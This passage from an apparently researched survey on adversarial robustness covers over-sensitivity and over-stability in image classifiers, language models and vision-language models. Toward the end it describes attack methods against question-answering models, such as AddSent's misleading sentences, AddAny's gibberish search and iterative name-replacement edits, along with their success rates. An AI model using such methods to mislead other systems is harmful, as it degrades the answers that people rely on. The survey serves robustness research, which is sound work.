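Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause lies in the data, because pictures contain "non-robust features". These are patterns that predict the label well, but people do not perceive them and a small change can destroy or reverse them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) contrasts these noise-like patterns with robust features, such as recognisable edges and combinations of colours. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, so a network will learn either kind.

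Their main experiment used adversarial noise as training data. They might alter a picture of a dog until a network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". The labels in the resulting dataset look wrong to a person. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that new networks trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary ones. The noise must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

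The dataset had two versions. In one, the new labels were random, so a picture's visible content gave no clue to its label. In the other, the visible content predicted the new label, but in a way that would mislead the network on ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that networks learned the non-robust features even in this second version.

Ilyas and colleagues also removed the non-robust features from the training pictures. Networks trained on the altered pictures were much harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

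This account explains transfer well, since networks that learn from different pictures of the same things can pick up the same patterns. It also makes it less clear that the network is making a mistake. If a pattern predicts the label, using it improves accuracy, and the network's sensitivity to it counts as over-sensitivity only because the oracle is a person who ignores the pattern. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* asks whether people would use such patterns if they could recognise them.

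The linear and feature accounts are largely compatible. Both treat the failure as a product of normal design and training. The linear account shows how far noise can move a score once the weights are fixed, and the feature account offers a reason why the weights have those values. They differ over whether a network must learn anything before noise can fool it. The linear argument applies to any weights, including untrained ones, whereas the feature account requires the network to have learned features that noise can exploit.

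Later work suggests that non-robust features are only part of the explanation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes adversarial examples that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates features that are accidents of the dataset from small patterns tied to things people see. These patterns may be less alien than their noisy appearance suggests.

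### A theorem about untrained networks

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. They proved that if the weights are random, a single step along the gradient reverses the network's decision with a probability of at least 95%.

The step is short, at most a constant times ‖x‖/√d for an image x with d input values, most of them not close to zero. For the photograph above, 1/√d is about 0.26%, though the theorem does not specify the constant. Daniely and Mehalel explain that a change of this order is essentially the smallest that could work. An earlier proof for convolutional networks needed larger changes and did not show how to find them.

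In the proof, the network outputs a single number whose sign is the decision. With high probability, the absolute value of this number is at most a, and the gradient at the image has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient also changes by at most C/3, so its length is still at least 2C/3. Following the gradient toward the opposite sign for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips.

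Because the gradient changes little near the image, the network is nearly linear there. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed this, whereas Daniely and Mehalel derive it for their networks. The theorem also shows that over-sensitivity can arise without learned features, since a network with random weights has none. It doesn't refute Ilyas and colleagues, since a trained network may be vulnerable for both reasons, and it doesn't explain why noise transfers between trained networks.

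The theorem's assumptions are quite far from practice. The network must have random weights, only two possible decisions, and a fixed number of layers, each narrower than the one before by at least a constant factor. Its activation function, the non-linear step applied after each layer's sums, must also be smooth. This excludes the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a sharp corner, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar methods would cover it.

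### Why text needs a different explanation

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and calculates with those. A researcher can add faint noise to the numbers, but the result generally doesn't correspond to an actual word. Someone typing a question can only swap one token for another, which changes many of the numbers by a large amount, and swapping every token would risk changing the meaning. Text edits therefore meet neither condition of the linear argument, which requires the changes to be tiny and to affect a huge number of inputs.

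An ordinary rewording can change a language model's answer even if nobody searched for one that would, whereas random noise rarely fools an image classifier. An explanation of over-sensitivity in text therefore has to account for why models respond to differences in wording that readers consider unimportant.

Many kinds of harmless edit can change a model's output. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of multiple-choice tests. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that superficial formatting choices could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Other studies found that scores depended on the order of the worked examples in the prompt, and that models favoured certain option letters, such as "A", so rearranging the answers could change which one a model chose. Some of this variation came from the scoring methods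 rather than the models' answers.

Language models are over-sensitive partly because of how they are trained. A model first learns to predict the next token from the ones before it, and wording helps it do this. People may ask for the same fact in an exam question or a casual message, but different text usually follows each. This training does not require the model to give the same answer to two versions of a question, although developers can add training on paraphrases.

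In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest that equivalent questions produce different internal states in the model, which then retrieves different information. They also suggest that models rely on associations with particular words. Both ideas are plausible, but the study looked only at the models' answers and tested neither.

### An experiment on familiar phrasing

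Janeiro and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the wording of the training text matters. They trained two small models from scratch, each with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). One learned from English web documents, and the other from the same documents after a language model had translated them into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but kept the information.

The researchers then gave both models multiple-choice tests in English. The usual scoring method calculates the probability the model gives each option's text after the question, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. The model trained on the original wording scored 72.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and the other scored 70.0%. On HellaSwag, which asks how a passage continues, the scores were 44.5% and 40.1%.

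Janeiro and colleagues propose ParaEval, which gives each option up to five alternative wordings and scores it by the most probable one. With this method, the two models scored 70.4% and 70.3% on ARC-Easy, and the model trained on the retranslated text moved slightly ahead on HellaSwag. Rewording the options would not supply any facts that translation had removed from the training documents, so most of the original gap seems to reflect familiarity with certain phrases.

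On a science question about how to identify a mineral, a small model ranked "Weigh the mineral" above the correct answer, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". When ParaEval allowed the name of this procedure, "Streak test", the model chose correctly. It assigned the name a probability nearly 90 million times higher than the description. Much of this difference comes from length, since a longer phrase's probability is the product of more probabilities. The usual corrections for length do not solve the problem, and in a comparison of English and Spanish models they widened the gap between the two.

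Janeiro and colleagues also tested larger open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table gives English scores on ARC-Challenge for three of them.

| Model | Benchmark's own wording | Best wording for the correct option only | Best wording for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.4% | 66.4% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.8% | 71.8% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.2% | 72.4% | 66.5% |

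For 6 to 9 questions in every 100, the test writer's phrasing of the correct option determined whether the model chose it. These figures show how much wording can matter, but they overstate how much the models know, because only the correct option gets extra chances to be chosen through rewording. When every option is reworded, the models gain about as many correct answers as they lose.

ParaEval closed nearly all of the gap between English and Spanish on most tests in the small matched models, but it closed less of the gap in the large models. On ARC-Challenge, for example, Llama's gap fell from 7.3 points to 6.3. The large models did not learn from matched English and Spanish texts, so some of their remaining gap may be a real difference in knowledge. The results are also based on the probabilities that models assign to given answers, and most people don't use models that way.

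### The same question in other words

Faghih and colleagues tested written answers to questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased each question several times. The researchers discarded versions that shared too many words with the original, then used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. They gave the questions to 13 models with random variation turned off.

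Average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original questions, and always within 7.3. Individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured this with the mismatch rate, the share of questions for which the verdict on the original differed from the most common verdict across its paraphrases. On the fact-based tests, a verdict could be right, wrong or "not attempted". The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study.

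| Test | Right on the original | Right on the original and every paraphrase | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 58.5% | 9.1% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 70.0% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 84.6% | 4.9% |

On SimpleQA, gains and losses again nearly cancelled out. When answers were judged by the most common verdict, paraphrasing turned 11.3% of GPT-4.1's right answers into failures and 7.2% of its failures into right answers. Because the model had failed on more questions than it got right, slightly more than 4 questions in 100 changed in each direction, and accuracy moved only from 38.3% to 38.4%. The gains also count against the idea that the models had simply memorised the benchmark's wording, since memorisation would not explain them.

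Some mismatches involve no right answer. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA although it got only about 1% of the questions right. Nearly all its changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, so a user would lose little from them.

The drop from 94.0% to 70.0% on GSM8K is probably inflated. When people checked a sample of the GSM8K paraphrases, they agreed with the automatic checks in 92.4% of cases. Each question had about eight paraphrases, so if the other 7.6% changed the question's meaning and were spread at random, about half of all questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. A faulty paraphrase can lead to a wrong answer, though it doesn't always.

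Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter check, in which GPT-5 also had to approve every paraphrase. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. For Llama-3 8B, a weaker model, it barely changed, from 13.7% to 13.1%. They conclude that their findings hold under stricter checking. The general pattern does hold, but for the strongest models, a third to a half of the instability measured on this test seems to have come from bad paraphrases.

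The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often a question's paraphrases led to conflicting verdicts. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the figure is 15% of questions in the main table, but the appendix implies more than 26%. Only the higher figure is consistent with the drop to 70.0%.

Faghih and colleagues argue that models have knowledge they fail to use reliably, since the models often got at least one version of a question right. They tried to recover this knowledge by asking the models to paraphrase a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more right answers, but the gains were small and most of these models also gave more wrong ones. Qwen3-8B's right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%. Much of the effect came from models declining fewer questions.

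### Larger models, reasoning and the models of 2026

Faghih and colleagues tested the effect of model size and reasoning by running six Qwen3 models with and without long written reasoning before the answer. The table shows the models' mismatch rates on the two fact-based tests.

| Parameters | SimpleQA, no reasoning | SimpleQA, reasoning | TruthfulQA, no reasoning | TruthfulQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
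| 0.6 billion | 9.1% | 28.4% | 21.9% | 20.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8% | 13.7% | 23.1% | 17.7% |
| 4 billion | 20.3% | 18.8% | 19.0% | 10.9% |
| 8 billion | 16.3% | 20.2% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| 14 billion | 16.3% | 19.2% | 11.7% | 9.9% |
| 32 billion | 15.0% | 20.5% | 13.7% | 9.5% |

Larger models were generally more consistent. The trend is clearest in mathematics, where the mismatch rate on GSM8K without reasoning fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest. As an exception, the smallest model had a low mismatch rate on SimpleQA without reasoning, but it declined to answer about 90% of the questions, which left few answers that could differ.

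Reasoning helped on TruthfulQA at every size. It also helped on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, where the share of problems that the largest model solved in every wording rose from 76.7% to 93.6%. On SimpleQA, however, reasoning made the three largest models less consistent, probably because it can correct a misread problem but cannot supply an obscure fact that the model never learned. The largest model got about 4% of SimpleQA questions right with or without reasoning. With reasoning, it split the rest more evenly between wrong answers and refusals, so it could switch between the two more often when the wording changed.

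These comparisons are approximate because the researchers dropped answers that their automatic judges disagreed on. The TruthfulQA results for the largest model cover 388 questions without reasoning but only 275 with it. If the dropped questions were the ambiguous ones, part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from an easier set of questions.

Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026. The newest proprietary models in the main experiments of Faghih and colleagues are from the GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025. The large models that Janeiro and colleagues call "frontier", Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024. For newer models, Janeiro and colleagues cite *Brittlebench*, which found that harmless edits such as typos reduced the performance of frontier models by up to 12%.

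Prompt format strongly affected GPT-5.6 Sol in the hospital experiment by Greiche and colleagues, which also shows that at least some models from 2026 are still over-sensitive. But the tests differ too much to show whether the problem is smaller than it was a year earlier.

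## Over-stability in image models

Szegedy and colleagues looked for pictures that seem identical to people but get different labels from a network. To find over-stability, researchers instead hold the network's output fixed and look for pictures that people would label differently.

### Inputs that share an output

The pre-image of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. For a given image x, Jacobsen and colleagues define three such sets. They contain every image x* that has

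- the same values as x at some layer i, so that Fᵢ(x*) = Fᵢ(x);
- the same class scores, so that F(x*) = F(x);
- the same label, so that f(x*) = f(x).

Each set lies inside the next. For example, an image with scores of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" and another with scores of 9 and 3 get the same label despite their different scores. (The paper prints the last inclusion backwards.)

Pre-images are large in ordinary networks because many of the operations discard information. For example, ReLU turns both −2 and −5 into zero. A classifier that reduces the 150,528 values of a colour photograph to 1,000 scores must discard a lot of detail. It should do so, because a cat is still a cat when it moves to the other side of the picture. This becomes a problem when a pre-image also contains pictures of other things.

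### Running a network backwards

The pre-images of an ordinary network are hard to explore because its layers discard information that can't be recovered. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built an invertible network, in which every step can be undone. A simple invertible layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs a and b + g(a), where g is a small network. Because the output includes a, we can recompute g(a) and subtract it to get b back.

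An invertible network has as many output values as input values. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, that means 150,528 outputs. The first 1,000, written z_s, serve as the class scores. The other 149,528 form a remainder, z_n, which the classifier ignores. The researchers then combined two images, A and B, as follows:

1. Run A through the network and keep its scores, z_s.
2. Run B through the network and keep its remainder, z_n.
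3. Join the two and run the network backwards to get a new image, F⁻¹(z_s, z_n).

The new image has exactly the same 1,000 ImageNet scores as A, but it looks like B. The researchers call it a metamer, a colour-science term for lights that differ physically but look the same. The metamers looked close to natural photographs, with occasional coloured blotches. The method also worked on handwritten digits.

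Because the network is invertible, every combination of scores and remainder belongs to some image, so an image with A's scores and B's remainder had to exist. That image looks like B, although it could have looked like A, a mixture of the two, or noise. This means that the scores hold very little of what people use to recognise the picture.

Like the misread digit, the new image is an example of over-sensitivity if we take B as the reference input, because the method does not limit the size of the edit. Tramèr and colleagues later studied digits altered by edits of limited size.

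The network classified images reasonably well, so its over-stability is not a side effect of failing to learn the task. Its top choice was wrong on 29.5% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 30.4% for the smaller ResNet-18.

### Two spheres

No formula gives the correct label for a photograph, so Jacobsen and colleagues also used an artificial task with a known formula. The network has to decide which of two spheres a point in 100 dimensions lies on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 10, so only the point's distance from the centre matters.

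An invertible network trained on 500,000 points classified another 100,000 without error. But in a flat slice of the space that passed through an ordinary point and a metamer, the researchers could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. Another classifier, trained only on the remainder, also reached 100% accuracy and did not have this weakness in the slice. The remainder therefore contained information about the radius that the original classifier did not use.

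A simpler example from the paper shows how perfect accuracy can coexist with this failure. A classifier measures a point's distance from the centre using only 99 of the 100 coordinates and answers "outer" if it exceeds 5.5. On the outer sphere, a single coordinate typically has a size of about 1. The classifier makes a mistake only if the missing coordinate is larger than about 8.4, which practically never happens in a random sample, so a test on ordinary points would never reveal that it ignores a coordinate. But raising the missing coordinate of any point on the inner sphere to about 10 moves the point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's answer.

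### A check on an ordinary network

To test whether the problem was specific to invertible networks, Jacobsen and colleagues tried a similar attack on a standard ResNet-152. This network can't run backwards, so they adjusted the pixels of one image in 3,000 small steps to bring its 1,000 scores closer to those of another. Each adjusted image still showed its original content, but its scores approximately matched those of the other image.

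This check is weaker evidence of over-stability than the invertible experiment. It closely resembles the noise search that Szegedy and colleagues used, except that the target is a full set of scores instead of one wrong label. A network that is only over-sensitive could produce the same result, because faint noise might push its scores to almost any values. The check does show that images with matching scores can differ in content in an ordinary network.

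### What cross-entropy training rewards

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute over-stability largely to cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers. For one training image, the cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If the network uses enough features of the image to make p = 0.99, the loss is only about 0.01. Using more evidence about the object could reduce the loss by no more than that, so training does very little to make the network use it.

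They express this with mutual information. The mutual information I(y;x) is the amount by which knowing x reduces our uncertainty about y, usually measured in bits. If y is the correct label, then for an invertible network

I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n|z_s).

- I(y;x) is everything the picture reveals about its label.
- I(y;z_s) is what the class scores reveal about the label. Cross-entropy training increases this term.
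- I(y;z_n|z_s) is what the remainder would add for someone who already knew the scores.

The last term can be zero even when the remainder fully determines the label. Suppose that a collection contains equal numbers of 3s and 7s, and every 3 but no 7 has a white dot in the corner. The label carries one bit of information. If the scores depend only on the dot, they supply the whole bit, so I(y;z_s) = 1 and I(y;z_n|z_s) = 0. The remainder contains the shape of the digit, which also identifies the label perfectly but adds nothing once the dot is known. If the dots are then placed at random, I(y;z_s) falls to 0 and I(y;z_n|z_s) rises to 1. The network learned to use the dot instead of the shape, and its training loss did not show this.

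The remainder of the real network did contain such duplicate information. A separate classifier trained on the remainders of handwritten digits had an error rate of 0.34% on the test images, compared with 0.39% for the network's own scores.

### Beyond invertible networks

The formula above relies on invertibility, because it assumes that the scores and the remainder together preserve everything in the picture. But a version of it holds for any network. The scores F(x) are calculated from the picture, so

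I(y;x) = I(y;F(x)) + I(y;x|F(x)),

where the last term is what the picture would add for someone who already knew the scores. In an ordinary network, this information may have disappeared several layers earlier. Invertibility makes it possible to find the unused information and edit it, but the argument about what training rewards does not depend on it.

Jacobsen and colleagues also tested that argument on an ordinary network, a ResNet, by planting clues like the white dot in images of handwritten digits. In one dataset, the position of a single pixel at the left edge indicated the label. In another, each digit had its own type of background texture. The ResNet made no errors on the training images in either set. When the researchers removed the pixel from the test images, the error rate was 73.8%, and when they paired textures with digits at random, it was 87.8%. Guessing among ten digits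 would give 90%. The network had learned to rely on the clue and hardly used the digit's shape.

This network has both failures for the same reason. It changes its answer when an irrelevant pixel disappears but keeps it when a 3 replaces a 7 on the same texture. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe fit the same explanation.

However, the planted clues were perfect predictors, and clues in ordinary photographs rarely are. Cross-entropy also allows a network to use all the evidence but doesn't require it, so the choice of clues must also depend on the data and the network's design. The researchers' best evidence that the loss itself matters is that a modified loss, which they propose as a remedy, reduced these errors. To support the wider claim that ordinary networks share the problem, they cite similarities between ResNets and invertible networks, and an earlier study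 of the spheres task in which a network ignored up to 60% of the relevant dimensions and was still almost perfectly accurate.

### Altered pictures of familiar things

Many current systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the question. Researchers can test such a model for over-stability by altering a familiar object in a picture and asking about the changed part.

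*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on altered pictures: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. For example, the researchers used an image generator to add a leg to each of 91 animals, and people reviewed the results. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Every model answered every counting question correctly on the unaltered pictures. The table gives the averages for the altered pictures.

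| Subject | Change | Correct | Usual answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Altered element, such as an extra stripe | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |

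Since the models got all the originals right, the last column is close to an over-stability rate. It averages 87.5%, and accuracy averages 9.2%.

Vo and colleagues report a higher overall accuracy of 17.05% because they include two other subjects. One is grids with an irregular cell, which have no familiar original. The other is optical illusions, half of them unaltered, with yes-or-no questions on which guessing would score 50%. The often-quoted fall from 100% to 17% therefore compares different sets of tasks. The fall is larger on the five subjects that can be compared directly.

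People had little trouble with the altered pictures. In a study with 78 participants, those who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. Even those who saw it for a fifth of a second were right half the time.

The wording of the question does not fully explain the problem either. When shown an original animal and its altered copy side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs, the models gave the correct answer, no, in only 11.8% of cases. Telling them to answer only from what was visible raised overall accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Removing the background, which for animals left little more than the legs, raised accuracy much more, from 17.05% to 38.1%. This suggests that recognising a familiar object prompts the models to give the usual answer.

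### Does the model lose the extra leg or ignore it?

A wrong count could mean that the image encoder didn't capture the extra leg, or that it did and the rest of the model didn't use the information. Vo and colleagues tested this on a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, by training a simple classifier on the output of its image encoder to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time. The full model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

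The language model's last layer also contained much of the information, since a classifier trained on the values there was still right 89.1% of the time. This resembles the unused remainder in the invertible network, except that the language model does use this layer to produce its answer.

The result calls for some caution because an image generator made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones. The simple classifier trained on thousands of examples and may have learned to detect traces of the editing as well as the legs. When the researchers repeated the test with four and five plain rectangles, the classifier on the encoder's values scored 99.4% and the complete model 65.5%, so the familiarity of the objects explains only part of the gap between the two.

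The cross-entropy argument plausibly explains the animal results. Language models also learn by cross-entropy, with the next token as the label. If almost every puma in the training data has four legs, recognising the puma is enough to predict "four", and counting the legs adds no information. Vo and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one of their results fits it. Moondream, a model of only two billion parameters trained to mark the position of each object it counts, answered correctly for 74.4% of the altered animals. Recognising the species is not enough to mark where each leg is. Moondream still answered correctly for only 1.8% of the altered game boards, so this kind of training does not solve the problem everywhere.

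### Results for models from 2026

The newest models in that study, GPT-5 and Grok-4, scored 30.7% and 17.7% across all seven subjects. GPT-5 scored 84.7% on the altered chess positions but only 4.8% on the animals.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including several from 2026, on 554 pairs of pictures. An image generator made each original and then changed the number of one feature, producing, for example, a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. People checked every pair. The models chose from four possible counts, with their reasoning modes turned off.

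Average accuracy was 91.6% on the originals and 49.5% on the altered pictures. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong count for 11.4%. If they were simply bad at counting, the errors would be spread more evenly. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the originals, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered pictures right. The two best open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the altered pictures, higher than both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

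People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. These figures slightly overstate human accuracy, because each is a majority vote of 25 people who had first passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered. The trial showed them that strange counts were possible, but knowing this probably explains little of the gap between people and models, since warning the models that some pictures were altered raised their average only to 53.8%.

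The accuracies of 17% and almost 50% in the two studies, a year apart, are not directly comparable, because many of the changes in *CounterCount* are more conspicuous than one extra leg and most of its counts are small. The four answer options made little difference, since the models still got 46.8% right when they had to supply the number themselves. In *CounterCount*, the models gave the usual count in 64–67% of cases when a feature was missing, compared with 22–36% when there were extra ones. They did worst on insects and other crawling creatures, with 20% correct, and best on buildings, with 82%.

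Size alone doesn't predict how over-stable a model will be. Vo and colleagues compared a small and a large model from each of two families, and in both families the larger model gave the usual answer more often. Alzahrani and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models usually did better, except in the Gemma 3 family.

The two studies also got different results when they named the object in the question. Alzahrani and colleagues found that asking about "this animal" instead of "this parrot" made almost no difference, and concluded that the picture itself triggers the usual answer. In the earlier study, naming the object lowered the accuracy of two models by 4.75 points on average. The largest drop was on chess and xiangqi positions, which *CounterCount* does not include. Accuracy on animals did not drop, but it was already close to zero.

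Turning on reasoning raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of only 3.8 points in four open-weight models. Alzahrani and colleagues did not report this comparison for Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, so these two models' scores may understate what they can do when they reason first.

The researchers also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation. In two models, the altered region received 20–35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Increasing the attention to that region improved accuracy by only 3.3 points on average across 14 models, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each. The small gain suggests that too little attention to the right place is only part of the problem. Vo and colleagues had also found cases in which a model attended to all five rings of an altered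 Audi logo and still answered "four".

Image generators seem to have a similar tendency, which makes these tests hard work to build. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 110 of 302 generated pictures with unusual counts passed review, compared with 120 of 135 with unusual colours, though some of the rejected pictures were merely ambiguous or of poor quality. As with the altered digits, people have to check that each edit worked. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also uses the original picture in each pair to check that a model can answer the question at all, which helps to separate over-stability from an inability to count.

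## Over-stability in language models

Vision-language models often give the usual count even when a picture has been altered to show a different number, and text models make a similar mistake with familiar wording. A text model may take a sentence for the answer to a question because the two share most of their words, or give the usual solution to a well-known puzzle after someone has changed its conditions.

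### How AddSent builds a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang worked with SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a stretch of words from its paragraph. Their main method, AddSent, writes a sentence that looks like an answer to the question but isn't one, and adds it to the end of the paragraph. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works as follows:

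1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites and swaps names and numbers for similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. **Invent an answer.** The program assigns the correct answer to one of 26 types and looks up a fixed fake answer for that type, in this case "Central Park".
3. **Form a sentence.** About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
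4. **Have people correct it.** Five crowd workers each edit the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

The first step ensures that the sentence is about something other than what the question asks about. AddSent then tries every approved version on the system under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A simpler variant, AddOneSent, picks an approved version at random, so its choice doesn't depend on the system.

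Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 questions and scored them with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. For example, if the correct answer is "Central Park" and a system answers "Park", everything in its answer is correct but half of the correct answer is missing, so its F1 is 67%. The table shows average scores.

| | Original paragraph | AddOneSent | AddSent |
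|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

AddSent makes people look easier to mislead than they were. It counts the worst result from up to five versions of each paragraph, and people would probably make at least one mistake even if they were given the same text five times. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison, in which the systems lost 28.8 points and people lost 3.4.

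The systems and people also made different kinds of errors. When the four main systems Jia and Liang tested failed on questions they had answered correctly before the sentence was added, 96.6% of the new answers came from that sentence. The figure for people was 27.3%, so most of their errors had nothing to do with it. In a check of 100 failures, only one added sentence could pass as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

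### Is this over-stability or over-sensitivity?

As with the Tadakatsu sentence, whether a system that switches to "Central Park" counts as over-sensitive depends on which inputs we compare. Welbl and colleagues compare whole paragraphs, and under that comparison it does.

Jia and Liang call the weakness over-stability because they compare the added sentence with one that would answer the question. If a paragraph said, "The ABC division of Central Park handles domestic television distribution," a system should answer "Central Park". If we change "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", the sentence no longer answers the question. A system that still answers "Central Park" is over-stable because it has not responded to the change. Jia and Liang never tested systems on the version that answers the question, so their label is an inference about why the systems failed.

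The 96.6% figure supports that inference. If any extra text disrupted these systems, their wrong answers should have come from all over the paragraph. But another of Jia and Liang's tests fits over-sensitivity better. AddAny searches for the ten words, usually gibberish, that lower a system's score the most when added to a paragraph. It cut the average F1 of the four main systems from 75.7 to 6.7, even though gibberish contains no statement that a system could mistake for the answer. The average still fell to 46.1 when the search was limited to common English words and did not deliberately include words from the question.

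AddSent's sentences also transferred better between systems than AddAny's gibberish. The gibberish that AddAny found for one system cut that system's F1 to 2.7, but cut another's only to 48.8. When AddSent targeted the first system, its sentences cut the two scores to 34.2 and 32.7. AddSent therefore seems to exploit a weakness that the systems share, while AddAny relies more on the quirks of each one.

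How a failure is labeled affects what counts as fixing it. A system that ignored every sentence added near the end of a paragraph would pass the test as Welbl and colleagues describe it, but it might still confuse ABC with NBC. Jia and Liang saw something similar when they retrained a system on such sentences.

### Questions altered until they have no answer

Welbl and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by changing the question instead of the passage. They used SQuAD2.0, which adds more than 43,000 questions that cannot be answered from the passage, and a version of BERT trained to reply "no answer" to them. If an altered question cannot be answered from the passage, "no answer" is therefore the correct output, and the model can produce it.

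Welbl and colleagues counted an edit as a success only if it raised the probability of the model's old answer, as happened with the question about Fort Caroline. In symbols, if ŷ is the model's answer to the original input x, the altered input x′ must satisfy

P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x).

A program searches for such an edit in rounds. In each round, it replaces a name in the question with other names of the same type, chosen at random from lists of about 5,000. It keeps the five versions that raise the probability most and alters those in the next round. It stops as soon as one version meets the condition. A second form of the attack replaces other words with words of the same part of speech, such as "patronized" with "betrayed".

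Replacing names succeeded on 34% of questions with a single round and 32 candidates. Deeper searches succeeded on 44.0% with 32 candidates per step, 50.3% with 64, 52.7% with 128 and 54.7% with 256. Replacing other words succeeded on more than 60% of questions with the smallest budget and on 95% with a large one.

But many of the word replacements didn't do what the researchers intended. Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful edits of each kind and classified them.

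| Result of the edit | Names | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: a different answer, or none | 84% | 51% |
| Same correct answer as before | 5% | 15% |
| Incoherent question | 5% | 24% |
| Syntax error | 6% | 10% |

One of the invalid edits replaced "annual" with "every year", which doesn't change the correct answer. Multiplying the highest success rates by the shares of valid edits gives about 46% for names and 48% for other words. These rough estimates suggest that the second attack's higher success rate comes almost entirely from invalid edits.

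Even the corrected figures don't measure how often the model is over-stable. A search with six rounds and 256 candidates can try up to 7,680 questions (5 × 6 × 256) for each original, so a success shows only that some edit misleads the model, which might still notice a typical change of name. The model's original answer was also often wrong. It matched the reference exactly on only 56.4% of the questions where the attack succeeded, compared with 73.0% overall. However, requiring the probability to rise can make the figures understate over-stability, because it excludes cases where the model kept its answer with slightly less confidence.

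RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, was less vulnerable. Replacing names succeeded on 34.5% of its questions, compared with 54.7% for BERT. An attack also worked on BERT for 90.7% of the questions where one worked on RoBERTa, so the weakness depends partly on the question and its passage, not only on one model's weights.

### When the input is nonsense

Other researchers changed the input so drastically that it stopped making sense. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a method called input reduction, which removes the least important word from a question again and again for as long as the model's answer stays the same. The importance of a word xᵢ is

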